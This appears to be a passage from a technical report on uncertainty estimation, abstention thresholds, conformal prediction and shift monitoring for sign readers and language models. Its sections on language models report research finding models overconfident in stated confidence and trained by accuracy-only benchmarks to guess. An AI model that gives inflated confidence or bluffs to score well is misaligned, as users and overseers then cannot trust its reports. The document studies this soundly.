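None of these scores comes with a bound on how often the model is wrong. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed the uncertainty wrapper to provide one. The wrapper treats the model as a black box and estimates the chance of error from the conditions under which it is operating.

Engineers build it in four steps:

1. They list *quality factors*, which are conditions that can occur within normal use and make errors more likely, such as rain, darkness, blur or a dirty lens. For each one they choose a way to measure it at runtime. Rain might come from a rain sensor or from a small network that detects rain in images.
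2. They run the model on labelled images and record the quality factors and whether each output was correct. An algorithm then grows a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is it raining?" and "is the blur above this level?", that sorts the images into groups with similar error rates. The final groups are the tree's leaves.
3. They send a fresh, representative set of labelled images through the tree and count the errors in each leaf. The images have to be new because the algorithm chose its questions to make the groups look different, and some of those differences will be luck.
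4. They calculate an upper bound on the error rate in each leaf, using the same binomial formula that testers use for a whole system.

Suppose 2,000 of the fresh images fall in the leaf for dry, bright and sharp conditions, and the model gets 6 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 0.3%, and the upper bound is 0.9% with k = 6, n = 2,000 and a confidence level of 99.9%. In the leaf for rainy, blurred conditions, 48 errors in 400 images give an observed rate of 12% and a bound of 18%.

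At runtime the wrapper measures the quality factors, follows the tree to a leaf and returns the stored bound. On a clear day, for example, it attaches "at most 0.9%" to the model's output. This bound is an aggregate guarantee for the leaf, so every image in the leaf gets the same number. A sign with a sticker across it also gets 0.9% if no quality factor measures stickers.

Splitting the data into leaves makes the signal more specific but weakens each bound. At 99.9% confidence, a leaf with 200 images and no errors can't support a bound below 3.4%. That confidence level applies to each leaf separately, so in a tree with 100 leaves the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 10%.

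The bounds hold only within the approved operating conditions, so the wrapper needs a separate check that those conditions are met, such as the car's GPS check. In their stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every output outside those conditions is wrong. On that assumption, if the GPS check gives a 2% chance that the car has left Germany, the combined chance of error is 0.98 × 0.9% + 2%, or about 2.9%. Most of that is the 2% chance that the car is outside Germany.

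In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper for a network that reads German traffic signs. They added nine kinds of artificial defect to the images, including rain, haze and motion blur, and the network misread 7.9% of the test images. They then extended the wrapper to use up to ten successive images of the same sign. A majority vote over the images seen so far cut the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. The extended wrapper's lowest upper bound on the chance of error was 0.72%, at a confidence level of 99.9%, and it gave this bound to 65.9% of cases.

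That bound may be too low for new signs. The calibration images came from only 392 image series, each showing one physical sign, and Groß and colleagues reused every series 28 times with different simulated conditions. If each sign counted as one trial, even zero errors on all 392 would support a bound no lower than about 1.7%. However, they found no overconfidence when they tested the wrapper on a separate set of 392 series.

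Groß and colleagues also tried combining signals by multiplying the chances of error for successive images, and the result was highly overconfident. Multiplication treats the errors as independent, but glare that spoils one image probably spoils the next as well.

The tree is easy to inspect, but its boundaries are sharp. If a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away, the prediction may fall into another leaf and get a very different bound. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* tested five smoother alternatives in simulated pedestrian detection. Averaging many trees was the most promising, but all five were harder to interpret than a single tree and took longer to run.

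There is less evidence about the check of operating conditions. Groß and colleagues left it out because all their images were within the approved conditions. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), which applied wrappers to blood sample analysis, left it out for the same reason.

### Scores for language models

A sign reader picks from a fixed list, but a language model can answer the same question in many ways. It writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, called its *token probability*. For example, an answer with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 has a token probability of about 0.68. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so developers often average the logarithms of the individual probabilities instead.

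The score takes almost no extra computation for anyone who can see the probabilities, but providers of commercial models often withhold them. It also measures how likely a particular wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. "Every 500 hours" and "after 500 operating hours" make the same claim, but the model divides its probability between them. Later training can also distort the probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after its initial training on text but less so after reinforcement learning.

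*Stated confidence* avoids the access problem. The user asks the model to add a confidence score from 0 to 100 to its answer, which takes only a few more tokens. The model generates the score as text, like the rest of the answer, so only a comparison with the model's actual errors can show how reliable the score is.

*Semantic entropy* uses neither probabilities nor self-reports. Software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups:

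H = −Σ P(g) ln P(g)

Here P(g) is the share of answers in group g. Suppose a technician asks a maintenance assistant how often to replace a filter, and five samples come back:

- "Every 500 hours."
- "After 500 operating hours."
- "Replace it at 500 h."
- "Every 250 hours."
- "Every 1,000 hours."

The first three answers mean the same thing, so the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.95. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.61, the maximum for five samples, even though three of them agree. If all five had meant 500 hours, the entropy would be 0.

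This takes five answers instead of one, plus up to ten comparisons, usually made by another language model, to decide which answers match. It also misses any error that the model repeats. If the assistant learned the interval from an outdated manual, all five samples may give the same wrong number. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that every method that relies on agreement between samples can miss consistent errors.

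A second model can sometimes check the first model's output against the input. For image captions, Sarkar and colleagues use a model that turns pictures and sentences into vectors and measures how close they are. The raw similarity score is poorly calibrated, because equally good matches can get different scores depending on the subject. Sarkar and colleagues improve the score by retrieving similar captioned images from a library and by comparing the caption with plausible wrong ones.

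### How well stated confidence tracks errors

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested a probability with every answer. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

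A lower Brier score is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence can expect a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The guesser is perfectly calibrated, so the best models' lower scores partly reflect knowing more answers, and the Brier score can't rank models on calibration alone.

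Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested several models on reading values from pictures of charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time but stated an average of only 89. A fallback that triggers when stated confidence is below 90 would treat these models very differently, for reasons that have little to do with their accuracy.

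Sánchez also had models search a folder of financial documents for answers. If a model used up its search budget without answering, the test software forced it to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 88% of the answers it gave freely and 44% of the forced ones. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 87% and 72%. Running out of searches was therefore a useful warning of error for these two models. The other four rarely or never ran out, even though they made many mistakes. The 44% comes from only 25 answers, and Sánchez warns that several of the study's conclusions depend on the automatic grader.

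Confidence was much less reliable on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The average forecast was 62%, but the model resolved only 9, or 10%.

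| Forecast | Problems | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts were far too high, but a randomly chosen success still had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Reviewers can use such a score to help decide which outputs to check first, but they can't treat it as a probability in a safety argument. The study probably overstates the model's overconfidence on ordinary questions, because choosing only problems with high forecasts tends to select those the model overrated, and predicting whether a future attempt will succeed is harder than rating a finished answer.

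*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared older and newer models in judging whether a text is faithful to its source. The newer models' verdicts were more consistent with their stated confidence. This makes the confidence score easier to interpret, but a model's verdict and confidence score can agree and both be wrong.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A language model can also abstain by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of training and testing models discourage this.

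The first part of their argument explains where the false answers come from. A model that has learned to imitate text gives every possible statement a probability, so one can turn it into a classifier by calling a statement valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's rate of generating errors is at least

2 × (the classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

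Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's total probability for statements above the threshold differs from that of the training text. Both corrections are usually small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and training on text pushes δ towards zero. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a classifier can't recognise a correct date it has never seen, and the model will therefore invent some. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

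Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even when the guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

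OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. But a model that abstains often can still be unreliable when it answers. The more cautious model answers 48% of the questions and gets 54% of those wrong, compared with 76% for o4-mini.

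Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence target t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A target of 75% means a penalty of 3 points, and 90% means 9.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on SimpleQA with the penalty for a wrong answer stated in the question. At penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. Under ordinary instructions, it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, but correct answers also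 fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, versions of the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero.

This shows that accuracy scores penalise a useful safeguard, but not how much of today's guessing comes from developers chasing those scores. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence that incentives affect guessing. Giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off, so somebody still has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Few users specify this in their questions, as Kalai and colleagues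 acknowledge.

### Signals by the question they answer

The rows are not ranked. Measuring how well any of these signals predicts errors in the intended use requires labelled data from that use.

| Question | Signal | Data needed to build it | Runtime cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the model favour this class? | Maximum softmax probability | None beyond training | Almost none |
| How often are outputs with this score correct? | Temperature-scaled probability | Labelled examples kept out of training | Almost none |
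| How widely is the probability spread over the classes? | Entropy | None beyond training | Almost none |
| Would a differently trained copy give another answer? | Ensemble disagreement | Several training runs | One pass per copy |
| Are the logits as large as they are for familiar inputs? | Energy score | Familiar examples, to set a threshold | Almost none |
| How far is this input from the known classes? | Mahalanobis distance | Features of labelled training examples | A small matrix calculation |
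| At most how often does the model fail in conditions like these? | Uncertainty wrapper | Labelled examples with measured quality factors, in two separate sets | Sensor readings and a tree lookup |
| Is the system within its operating conditions? | Position or sensor check | The approved limits | A sensor reading |
| How likely was this wording? | Token probability | Access to the model's probabilities | Almost none |
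| What chance of being right does the model report? | Stated confidence | None | A few extra tokens |
| Do repeated answers agree in meaning? | Semantic entropy | A way to compare meanings | Several answers and the comparisons between them |
| Does a second model find that the output fits the input? | External similarity score | A second model and, ideally, a library of examples | One pass through the second model, plus any retrieval |

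## Setting an abstention threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A confidence score affects what a system does only after someone chooses a threshold for it. The designers can assign penalties to errors and abstentions and calculate the threshold from those penalties, or they can choose an acceptable error rate and use labelled data to find a threshold that meets it.

### Chow's rule

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, credits C. K. Chow with formalising the first approach in 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs w and an abstention costs a. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p)w. The system should answer only when this is less than a, which means

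p > 1 − a/w

If missing a stop sign is 50 times as bad as slowing down for no reason, the car should keep its speed only when its confidence that there is no stop sign is at least 0.98. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language-model tests come from the same comparison.

This rule minimises the expected cost if p is calibrated for each input, but if the score is overconfident, the system will answer in cases where it should have abstained. The costs can also be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that it would be hard to assign a cost to an autopilot disengaging, and they prefer to start from a target error rate.

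### What a stricter threshold buys

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. At a low threshold, it answered 98.7% of them and got 23.6% of those wrong. A higher threshold cut the error rate on answered questions to 9.4%, but also reduced the share of questions answered to 63.7%.

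In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) had a network sort 10,000 small photographs into ten classes, then ranked its answers by entropy, most trusted first. The paper gives enough detail to show where the errors fall in this ranking. The last column is calculated from the reported error counts.

| Images answered | Errors | Accepted-error rate | Error rate among the images added in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
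| 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 7,000 | 43 | 0.61% | 1.8% |
| 8,000 | 98 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 9,000 | 281 | 3.1% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% | 43% |

Chow's rule uses the last column. If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, the system should stop answering when the chance of error reaches 10%, which happens at roughly 8,000 images. A limit on the accepted-error rate applies to the third column, which is an average, so a designer who accepts 3.1% is also accepting a thousand answers of which nearly one in five is wrong.

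Raising the threshold does not always lower the accepted-error rate. Doku proved that raising the threshold never increases this rate if and only if the scores have no "inversion zones". This means that for any two scores a < b, the answers scored between a and b are no more accurate than the answers scored b or above. Raising the threshold from a to b then discards answers that are no more accurate than the ones it keeps.

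### Selection with guaranteed risk

The obvious way to meet a 2% target is to try many thresholds on labelled data and take the lowest one with an observed error rate under 2%. But some thresholds will look good by luck, and this method tends to pick them. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, "selection with guaranteed risk", allows for that luck:

1. Choose a target r for the accepted-error rate and a small probability δ of ending up with a bound that is too low. Collect m labelled calibration examples that the model did not train on, and sort them by confidence score.
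2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle example. Count the accepted examples and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the accepted-error rate with the binomial formula that testers use for a whole system, at a confidence level of 1 − δ/⌈log₂ m⌉.
4. If the bound is below r, try a lower threshold, halfway down the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

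The correction in step 3 gives each bound at most a δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most δ. The last threshold may not meet the target, so the user has to compare its bound with r or keep the lowest threshold that passed.

As a simplified, hypothetical example, suppose we test five fixed thresholds for a sign reader on 2,000 calibration images, with a target error rate of 2% and δ of 5%. Each threshold's bound then needs a confidence level of 99%.

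| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed rate | Bound at 95% | Bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 900 | 2 | 0.22% | 0.70% | 0.93% |
| 0.95 | 1,300 | 7 | 0.54% | 1.01% | 1.23% |
| 0.90 | 1,500 | 15 | 1.00% | 1.54% | 1.78% |
| 0.80 | 1,700 | 24 | 1.41% | 1.98% | 2.23% |
| 0.60 | 1,900 | 49 | 2.58% | 3.26% | 3.56% |

The lowest threshold that passes at 99% confidence is 0.90, at which the reader answers about 75% of images. At 0.80, the observed error rate is well under 2% and the 95% upper bound is just under 2%, but the threshold fails at the 99% level needed to correct for trying five thresholds.

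Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof treats each threshold as if it were chosen in advance, but the search uses the labels seen so far to choose the next threshold. Gogulapati avoids this weakness by fixing the candidate thresholds on separate data before looking at any calibration labels.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's best-known result is on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. With about 25,000 calibration images, the procedure guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence. The network then answered 59% of about 25,000 other images and got 1.9% of those wrong. When only its best guess counted, the same 2% target cut the answer rate to 26%. Image classifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, but the method works the same way.

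In Gogulapati's study, the system had to abstain more often to meet the guarantee when fewer labels were available. The study corrected for testing 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the chosen rule accepted 846 images and made 15 errors (1.8%). The corrected upper bound on the error rate was 4.03%; without the correction it would have been about 2.7%. On the test images, the rule answered 85% and got 2.05% of those wrong. With only 250 calibration images, the answer rate fell to 71%, and a score based on distance from the training examples could not meet the target at any threshold. A safety argument should use the 4.03% bound, because the 2.05% describes one test sample and the 5% is a requirement.

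### Conformal prediction

Instead of abstaining, a sign reader can output every sign that it cannot rule out. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, controls how often the right answer is in that set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*:

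1. Define a score that is high when an answer fits the input badly, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that answer.
2. Calculate this score for the correct answer on each of n calibration examples.
3. For a set coverage of 1 − α, find the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these scores and call it q.
4. For a new input, output every answer with a score of at most q.

Suppose nine calibration images give scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.60. For 90% coverage, q is the ninth smallest score, 0.60, so the sign reader outputs every sign with a probability of at least 0.40. If a new image gets 0.84 for "stop" and 0.11 for "give way", the set contains only "stop". If a murkier image gets 0.52 and 0.45 for the same two signs, the set contains both.

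The proof assumes only that the nine calibration images and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. The new image then has a 1 in 10 chance of having the highest score. The correct sign can score above 0.60 and drop out of the set only in that case, so the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct sign.

This argument does not assume that the model is accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the prediction sets must then be so large that they are useless.

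An engineer might have the system answer when the set contains a single sign and abstain otherwise. The coverage guarantee does not apply to those answers alone. Suppose 90% of all sets include the right sign, 60% contain only one sign, and the larger sets always include the right one. The 10% of sets that miss the right sign are then all single-sign sets, so one answer in six is wrong.

### Controlling other kinds of error

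A set either contains the right answer or it does not, but many errors are matters of degree. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has a maximum B and never grows as a setting λ becomes more cautious. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration example i. The method picks the least cautious λ for which

[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

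The extra B is the loss the next case would add in the worst case. Exchangeability then guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have gone over 10% on their test images.

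This method suits the stop-sign target, which limits silent misses per sign rather than the accepted-error rate. The loss is 1 if the detector misses a sign and its score is high enough to avoid abstention, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can never create a new silent miss. With a limit of 0.002 and 4,999 calibration images that all contain a sign, the formula allows up to nine silent misses, since (9 + 1)/5,000 = 0.002.

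The 0.002 limit applies to the average over all the calibration samples the makers might have drawn, but they draw only one. If the scores have no ties and the detector makes enough misses for the limit to matter, about 46% of samples give a threshold whose true silent-miss rate is above 0.002.

The accepted-error rate doesn't fit the method, because it can go up when the threshold does. Abstaining on a right answer leaves the same errors spread over fewer answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that when a loss can increase as the setting becomes more cautious, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives two fixes. One replaces each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, which restores the guarantee but can be very conservative. The other does the same to the average loss, which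 gives a lower curve but drops the correction for sample size. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps. A well-behaved loss makes the chosen setting stable when one example changes, and that stability gives the guarantee. A procedure that is stable for another reason can therefore have a guarantee too.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by testing, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target. The method calculates how probable calibration results at least as good as those observed would be if the hypothesis were true, and it keeps the settings for which that probability is very small. It works for almost any measure of error, including the accepted-error rate. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, it comes with a confidence level.

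The makers can also get more out of the same data by testing the settings in an order fixed in advance, usually from most to least cautious, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ, with no correction for the number of tests. In the sign-reader example, the thresholds from 0.99 down to 0.80 all pass at 95%, and 0.60 fails. The sign reader can therefore use 0.80 and answer 85% of images instead of 75%, but only if the makers chose the order before they saw the counts.

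For silent misses, the same approach at 95% confidence allows four misses in 4,999 signs, compared with nine under conformal risk control. A release decision concerns one detector with one calibration sample, so the stricter limit is the right one.

Learn then Test can control several error rates at once. In one experiment with small photographs, the system could either flag an image as unfamiliar or output a set of labels. The targets were to flag at most 5% of familiar images and to leave the right label out of at most 1% of the label sets for the rest. The system met both targets at the promised confidence level, and it flagged over 99% of images from a different collection. The guarantee does not cover the 99% figure, which describes one kind of unfamiliar image.

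### What the guarantees average over

| Method | What it limits | Cases | Calibration samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Accepted-error rate | Average over answered cases | Holds for a share of at least 1 − δ |
| Split conformal prediction | Share of sets without the right answer | Average over all cases | Average |
| Conformal risk control | Any loss that never grows with caution | Average over all cases | Average |
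| Learn then Test | Almost any error rate | Average over all cases, or over answered ones | Holds for a share of at least 1 − δ |

All four need new cases to resemble the calibration cases, so the guarantees can fail when the operating data change or an attacker chooses the input.

The last column matters most when the sample is small. With nine calibration images, set coverage averages 90%, but about 13% of such samples give true set coverage below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 images, true set coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%, and they recommend about that many for most purposes.

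The coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, and more calibration data does not change that. Suppose nine-tenths of a sign reader's images are taken in daylight and one-tenth at night, and its prediction sets include the right sign 95% of the time by day and 45% by night. Overall coverage is the promised 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, but at night the sets leave out the right sign more often than they include it.

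### Why no method can guarantee every input

Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee 90% set coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the result for methods that predict a number with an interval. If such a method guarantees its coverage at every input, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly.

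The idea behind the proof also works for a reader that distinguishes 40 types of sign. A camera practically never produces the same image twice, so the calibration data contain no copy of a new image x. Two possible worlds could differ only in a region around x so small that the calibration images almost certainly miss it. In one world the signs in that region are all stop signs, and in the other they are all give-way signs. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method must treat x the same way in both. To meet its guarantee in either world, it has to include "stop" at least 90% of the time and "give way" at least 90% of the time. The same goes for the other 38 types, so the set must contain at least 36 of the 40 types on average. When the prediction is a distance or a temperature, the number of possible values is unlimited, and the same argument makes the interval grow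 without bound.

The result no longer applies if engineers assume that similar inputs have similar answers. Methods that rely on this assumption can approach the right coverage at each input as the sample grows. But engineers then have to defend the assumption in the safety argument, and it may fail when a sticker on a sign changes just a few pixels in the image.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, such as at least 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude way to achieve this is to use sets with 99.5% overall coverage. Even if all the errors fall in one-tenth of the cases, the error rate there is 0.5%/10% = 5%. These sets are typically much larger than 95% sets, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. The difficulty arises because the guarantee must hold for every such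 group, including groups that nobody would think of or care about.

### What remains possible

If the makers define the groups in advance, they can calibrate each one separately. The sign reader would have one value of q for daylight and another for night, and would use a clock or a light sensor to choose between them. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee. Each group also needs its own calibration data, with at least 9 examples for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the method has to output every possible answer. Even with these minimums, coverage will vary a lot between calibration samples.

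Makers can also calibrate separately for each correct answer, even though the system does not know the correct answer at runtime. They calculate a q for each type of sign, and the system includes "stop" in the set if its score is below the q for stop signs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a medical classifier that must be right for 95% of patients with cancer and 95% of those without. This guarantee is more useful for the stop-sign detector because it limits the share of stop signs for which the set omits "stop". A limit of 0.002 would require at least 499 images of stop signs.

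*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) reviews other ways to relax the requirement. One method handles overlapping groups, such as "night" and "rain", as long as the list is finite. Another guarantees coverage for a randomly shifted copy of the input, but this guarantee is harder to interpret.

Lee and Ren's own method limits how unevenly the errors can fall. Ordinary conformal prediction limits the average of the local error rates, which measure how often sets miss the right answer in each neighbourhood of the input space. Lee and Ren instead limit the root mean square of these rates, which gives extra weight to high ones. In the day and night example, the error rate is 5% for 90% of cases and 55% for the other 10%. The average is 10%, but the root mean square is √(0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²), or 18%, so a 10% limit on the root mean square would rule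 this reader out. Under that limit, the chance that a new case comes from a neighbourhood with an error rate of 50% or more is at most (0.10/0.50)² = 4%. A 10% limit on the average would allow up to 20%.

The guarantee is exact for any sample size and requires no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. In Lee and Ren's experiments, the prediction sets were about as large as those from ordinary conformal prediction when the ordinary method already performed evenly. But the makers have to decide what counts as a neighbourhood, and the method does not identify the ones where performance is poor. If they already suspect a problem with night driving, they will learn more by calibrating it separately.

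### Abstention can widen the gap between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention helped least where a model was weakest. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, and chose tasks in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube in the X-ray. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

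As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The results for the group with the lowest accuracy were much less encouraging:

- In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, cutting the answer rate from 100% to 50% raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%. In the next-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%.
- On the X-rays and two other datasets, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
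- In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

Jones and colleagues compared these results with a hypothetical system that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but distributed them randomly across the groups. The weakest group did worse under real abstention than under the hypothetical system.

This happens because a threshold removes uncertain answers, right or wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 images from a weak group. Of its high-confidence answers, 20 are right and 35 are wrong. Of its low-confidence answers, 20 are right and 25 are wrong. Its accuracy is 40%. If it abstains on the low-confidence answers, its accuracy falls to 36%, or 20 right out of 55. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers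 it if it starts below. In Doku's terms, the scores can have no inversion zones over the whole population and still have one within a group.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the error in the worst group, instead of the average error, before adding a threshold. This made the groups' accuracies much more similar. Abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, at close to the rate of the random comparison. This training needs a group label for each example, which developers often don't have.

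Makers who can label the groups in their calibration data can also bound the error rate on accepted examples in each group. Showing with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is at most 2% requires at least 149 accepted examples from that group, even if the model makes no errors on them, and more if the makers correct for testing several groups. They should also report each group's answer rate, because a model can meet the limit at night by abstaining on most night images, which leaves most night driving to the fallback.

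## Checking the signals when operating data change

The guarantees for abstention thresholds and prediction sets depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. They may no longer resemble them when lenses get dirty, new road signs appear, or the seasons change. Some changes raise the error rate without affecting any runtime signal, so testers need to measure how each signal behaves under the changes the system is likely to encounter.

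### A shift that abstentions barely reveal

In this invented example, a fleet's sign reader processes 10,000 images a month and abstains when its confidence score is below a fixed threshold. Between one month and the next, the fleet switches to a camera with a different lens.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Abstention rate | 20% | 25% |
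| Errors among accepted outputs | 40 | 300 |
| Accepted-error rate | 0.5% | 4% |

The accepted-error rate rises eightfold, while the abstention rate rises by just five percentage points. An engineer who tracks only abstentions could attribute that rise to a rainy month. All 300 errors scored above the threshold, so nothing marks them as doubtful.

Labeling a small sample of outputs would reveal the problem. Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen accepted outputs each month and investigate if they find four or more errors. They would investigate needlessly in about 2% of months at the old error rate, but at the new rate they would have a 96% chance of catching the change in the first month.

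### A test plan for four kinds of change

A signal that responds to one kind of shift can miss another, so each kind needs its own test.

| Change | Example | Test | Signals that could notice it | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded inputs | Fog, blur, a failing sensor | Add each defect to labelled images at several strengths, then repeat with real examples | Measured quality factors, novelty scores, ensemble disagreement, sometimes confidence scores | Defects that leave the scores high |
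| New classes | A sign that is not on the reader's list | Leave whole classes out of training, and collect real examples | Novelty scores, or a second model trained on many more classes | A new class that shares features with a known one |
| Changed class frequencies | Far fewer stop signs on motorways | Resample labelled data to different mixtures of classes | Counts of predicted labels over many outputs | Any frequency change, if engineers look at one output at a time |
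| Changed relation between input and answer | An ageing sensor gives a different reading for the same gas level | Split the data by date, place or piece of equipment | Fresh labels, or outside knowledge such as a maintenance record | Any such change, if the signals use only the inputs |

Real shifts often combine several of these. Winter brings dirty lenses, for example, but also more driving in the dark.

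Each test should use the same threshold as the product, because refitting the threshold to the shifted data makes a monitor look better than it will be in use. The tester records the answer rate, the accepted-error rate and the detection rate at each strength of the change.

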